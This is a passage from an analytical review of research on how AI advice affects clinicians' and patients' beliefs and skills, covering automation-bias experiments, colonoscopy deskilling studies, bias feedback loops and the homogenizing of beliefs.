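Those errors can be small. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* describes AI drafts that drop details, such as how certain a diagnosis is or when a symptom began, and drafts that add certainty the evidence doesn't support. If a draft changes "possible early pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the note still reads well and a tired doctor may sign it. A later model trained on that note would learn from a confident diagnosis that nobody had made.

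Evidence from outside the note is a better safeguard than a signature alone. A biopsy can confirm or refute a suspected cancer, and a later scan may reveal a fracture that the first report missed. Developers could give more weight to notes that agree with such results and correct those that don't. This would work well for cancers and fractures, but many everyday complaints, such as dizziness that passes in a week, never get a test that settles the diagnosis.

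## Do AI answers change what clinicians and patients believe and can do?

AI answers can change what people believe within minutes, and the new belief can persist, at least briefly, after the AI is removed. It is less certain whether clinicians lose skill over months. After their centres introduced AI, experienced endoscopists in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without it, but a Norwegian trial found no significant change after the AI was removed. Most of this evidence concerns AI that labels patients or marks images, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

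Corrections by clinicians are one of the few things that keep a model's errors out of later training data. Choudhury and Chaudhry warn that clinicians could lose the skill to make these corrections. A clinician who keeps that skill could still adopt the model's mistaken belief, and would then sign a draft containing the error even after reading it carefully.

### Sixty patients and a wrong label

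Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would abandon a wrong AI classification when their own patients' results contradicted it. They recruited 241 people online who said they worked as doctors, and analysed answers from the 223 who passed the attention checks. Those 223 had an average of more than ten years' experience. Participants imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. An AI system had supposedly labelled each patient as either highly sensitive or not very sensitive to the drug. The researchers invented the disease, the drug and the AI.

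Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label, in random order. She decided whether to give the drug, and the screen then showed whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, she rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was

effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The labels were meaningless in both experiments, because the recovery rates were the same for the two labelled groups.

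| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, yet physicians withheld the drug from 44 percent of them. At the programmed recovery rates, about 48 percent of that group would have recovered, compared with 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" group. Anyone who compared the two groups without checking who got the drug would have concluded that the labels were right. A model trained on such records could learn the same false distinction.

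The labels explain only the 20-point gap between the groups, although the ratings of the useless drug look worse. The rest fits an older finding, the illusion of causality, in which people tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. Small samples can also mislead a physician, and because the scale stopped at zero, chance errors would have raised the average rating. By a rough calculation, that accounts for about 10 points. Physicians could see the contrary evidence, since a typical physician left 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

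The experiments had no group without labels and no group with labels from another source, so they can't show that AI in particular caused the pattern. Doctors may trust any official-looking classification. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, with labels that it didn't attribute to AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

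That trust is partly reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues concede, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. This justifies the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 results. They gave those ratings immediately afterwards, so the experiments show an immediate influence but don't show whether it would last until the following week.

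### After the AI is switched off

Two of the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) measured what people did after the AI was removed. The participants were online volunteers, not clinicians, and the task required no medical knowledge. They looked at squares of dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, and diagnosed an invented disease according to which colour was more common.

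In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with AI advice and then 25 without it, while 99 others worked alone throughout. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples, but always wrong about those with 40 percent dark cells. On these samples, people with AI advice made errors 35 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people working alone. After the advice stopped, they still made errors 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent in the other group. In a further experiment, the error rate fell only from 37 to 33 percent when the advice stopped.

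Practising without the AI first did not protect people from its mistakes. Those who began alone made errors on 7 percent of the misleading samples, and on 37 percent once they had the AI's help. Four fifths of the participants in the experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. This casts doubt on the idea that doctors who learn a task unaided will be safe when they later use AI, although these participants had practised for only a few minutes.

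Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the unaided samples came immediately after the assisted ones. In their later study with the same task, the whole session took about 14 minutes. They did not bring participants back for a follow-up, so the experiments show only that a bias can outlast the advice by minutes.

The later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), gave half of its 198 participants a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. With the AI's advice, the warned group's error rate on the misleading samples was about 17 percent, compared with 30 percent for the group that got no warning. After the AI was removed, the rates were about 14 and 28 percent. In another experiment, people who had read the warning still made more errors than people who had never had AI advice.

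The warning didn't make people do worse on the samples where the AI was right. But they could classify nearly all of those correctly by themselves, so rejecting the AI's advice wouldn't have hurt their accuracy. A doctor who consults a model because she is stumped is more likely to make a mistake if she rejects good advice.

Evidence from practising clinicians is more limited. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively learned the model's criteria and started to apply them. Clinicians could learn bad criteria this way as easily as good ones.

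### A small bias that grows

A model can also exaggerate a human bias and pass it back to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one full round of this cycle, though not in medicine. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers said "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

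The program exaggerated the bias because doing so made its predictions more accurate. Suppose people's answers are random but 53 percent are "sad". A program that also says "sad" at random 53 percent of the time matches them in

0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%

of cases. A program that always says "sad" matches them in 53 percent. When the researchers trained the program on random answers with this slight tilt, it did call every group sad. With accurate answers and the same tilt, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. Medical records in which doctors disagree for no clear reason might therefore be more prone to this than records with firm diagnoses.

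Fifty new people then judged 300 groups of faces, giving their own answer before seeing the program's. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51 percent in the first block to 61 percent in the last. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no drift. The drift was smaller when the researchers presented the program as a person, so part of the difference came from the belief that a machine was answering.

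In another test, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated this share made their estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate, and both effects grew with practice. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both had influenced them equally. A faulty tool could therefore affect a clinician without her noticing.

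Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they didn't train another program on the newly biased answers. They therefore observed only one turn of the loop, not the repeated growth in bias that the self-referential learning loop requires. They observed it within single sessions and say further research is needed to find out how long the bias lasts.

### Did endoscopists lose skill?

Colonoscopy provides the best-known evidence that clinicians do worse without AI once they are used to it. Doctors pass a camera through the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live video. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked back at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres had done without AI, both before and after the centres introduced it.

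The share of these unassisted colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to HMP Global Learning Network. This six-point drop (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained when the researchers took patients' age and sex into account. Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior".

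The study was observational, so something else may have changed when the AI was introduced, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The computer scientist Catherine Menon, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says the study is the first with real-world data that might indicate deskilling in this field.

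Any loss without AI also has to be set against the gain with it. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which the software raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If both effects occurred in one hospital, and doctors used AI for a share *u* of colonoscopies, overall detection would rise when

*u* × 14.4 > (1 − *u*) × 6.0

which means using it in more than about 30 percent of them. Later studies in ordinary practice have found smaller gains or none, and then the balance is much less favourable.

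Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
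| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. Six of the 13 did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same. But the interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five points, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

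The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was running. For a doctor who has got used to waiting for a marker, searching the whole screen again is much easier than relearning what a flat adenoma looks like. On this reading, the Polish study detected a habit rather than a lasting loss of skill.

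The measures also differed. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, so doctors who had begun to miss mainly tiny ones would show a decline on that measure but not on the Norwegian one. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years of AI use. But doctors may have improved with experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

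The Polish and Norwegian studies both concern spotting shapes in a moving image, and neither involved LLMs. Working out why a patient is breathless takes knowledge and reasoning, which may fade faster or more slowly than the ability to spot shapes, or not at all. The trials of doctors using language models can't settle whether these abilities fade, because they mostly scored answers that doctors gave with the model available. A doctor whose own skill had declined could still score well with the model's help.

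### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A student who uses a language model from her first year may never acquire a skill that an experienced doctor already has but could lose. Liu and colleagues call this never-skilling. In their example, a junior student asks the model for the possible causes of sudden breathlessness and so never learns to tell a heart problem from a lung problem.

Among the colonoscopy studies, the results for the less experienced Norwegians come closest to testing this. They found more polyps with AI, and the researchers expected them to keep that improvement, but afterwards their detection was not significantly better or worse than before they used AI. An average of 17 months passed between the phases before and after AI, long enough for trainees to improve through ordinary practice, so the AI may have slowed their progress slightly without causing a visible decline.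 Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The clearest experiment with language models comes from school mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with practice problems, then tested them without any. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse on the test. They had apparently copied solutions they couldn't reproduce. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers, instead of answers, improved practice results even more and largely removed the harm.

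This is good evidence that a language model can hinder learning, and that the model's design matters. But it covers short lessons in one subject, not years of medical training, and medical students have stronger reasons to learn than students doing a school exercise.

AI can also help people learn. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial in which medical students using an AI-driven learning platform averaged 84.5, compared with 81.7 for the others. The students with the platform also spent 41.5 percent more time learning each day and read 48.3 percent more literature. The platform may have worked mainly by getting students to study more, which is still a benefit but doesn't show that they learned more per hour. Better academic scores also don't prove that students reason better with patients. The dot experiment gives more direct evidence of learning, since people who used the accurate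 algorithm improved at estimates they made before seeing its answer.

The same review reports that trainees who rely heavily on AI tend to score lower on critical thinking. This is a correlation, and weaker students may turn to AI more often. It is more useful to distinguish between delegating a chore, such as finding a reference range, and delegating the reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest giving students AI-written lists of diagnoses, some of them plausible but physiologically impossible, so that students have to find the flaw. The exercise is sensible, but the review reports no trial of it.

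### Do people who use the same model come to think alike?

If thousands of doctors consult the same few models, they may start to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The tissue experiments showed this on a small scale. Some samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither diagnosis was correct, and the AI never advised anyone on them. In the last experiment, people who had started with the AI chose the diagnosis that matched its bias 74 percent of the time on these samples, compared with 53 percent for those who had started alone. Two people picked at random would therefore agree 62 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second.

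Agreement between doctors is good when they are right, but a second opinion catches fewer errors when both doctors tend to make the same ones. Suppose two doctors are each wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, the second doctor will be right in 90 percent of the cases where the first is wrong. Now suppose both follow the same model, which misleads them together in 5 percent of cases, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each is still wrong in 10 percent of cases, but the second doctor is right in only 47 percent of the cases where the first is wrong. A hospital that measured only individual accuracy wouldn't notice the change.

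Evidence from outside medicine suggests that shared models narrow what people write. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that people who got ideas from a language model wrote short stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. Medical notes may be less vulnerable because the patient supplies the facts. In the trial of the chatbot PreA in China, notes that specialists wrote with the chatbot's reports were hard to tell apart from notes written without them. But the trial looked for copying after a single consultation, and gradual narrowing over years could look quite different.

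Tianyi Qiu and colleagues extended this worry to society as a whole in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). They propose that models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to users, who become surer of them. Later models then learn from those users, until the variety of beliefs disappears and even a false belief can become fixed. Unlike the loss of variety in models trained on their own output, this process also changes people.

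The researchers tested the lock-in hypothesis with simulations that used language models in place of people, and with records of real conversations with GPT models. In the conversations, the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks. What people type to a chatbot may also be more or less varied than what they believe. The simulations show that lock-in can happen under the researchers' assumptions. Neither test followed real people's medical beliefs over time.

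Medicine has some protection because clinical trials keep producing evidence that doesn't come from models. A trial can discredit a treatment that every model recommends, if somebody still doubts the treatment enough to run one. Everyday experience offers less protection, as shown by the physicians who saw 60 results and still believed a useless drug worked.

Chatbots can also weaken firmly held beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against it. Some of the theories concerned COVID-19. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. This is better evidence of a lasting change than any of the experiments on inherited bias, and the change was towards the truth. But the researchers had instructed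 the model to argue against the belief, and a patient who asks a chatbot to confirm what she already thinks may get very different answers.
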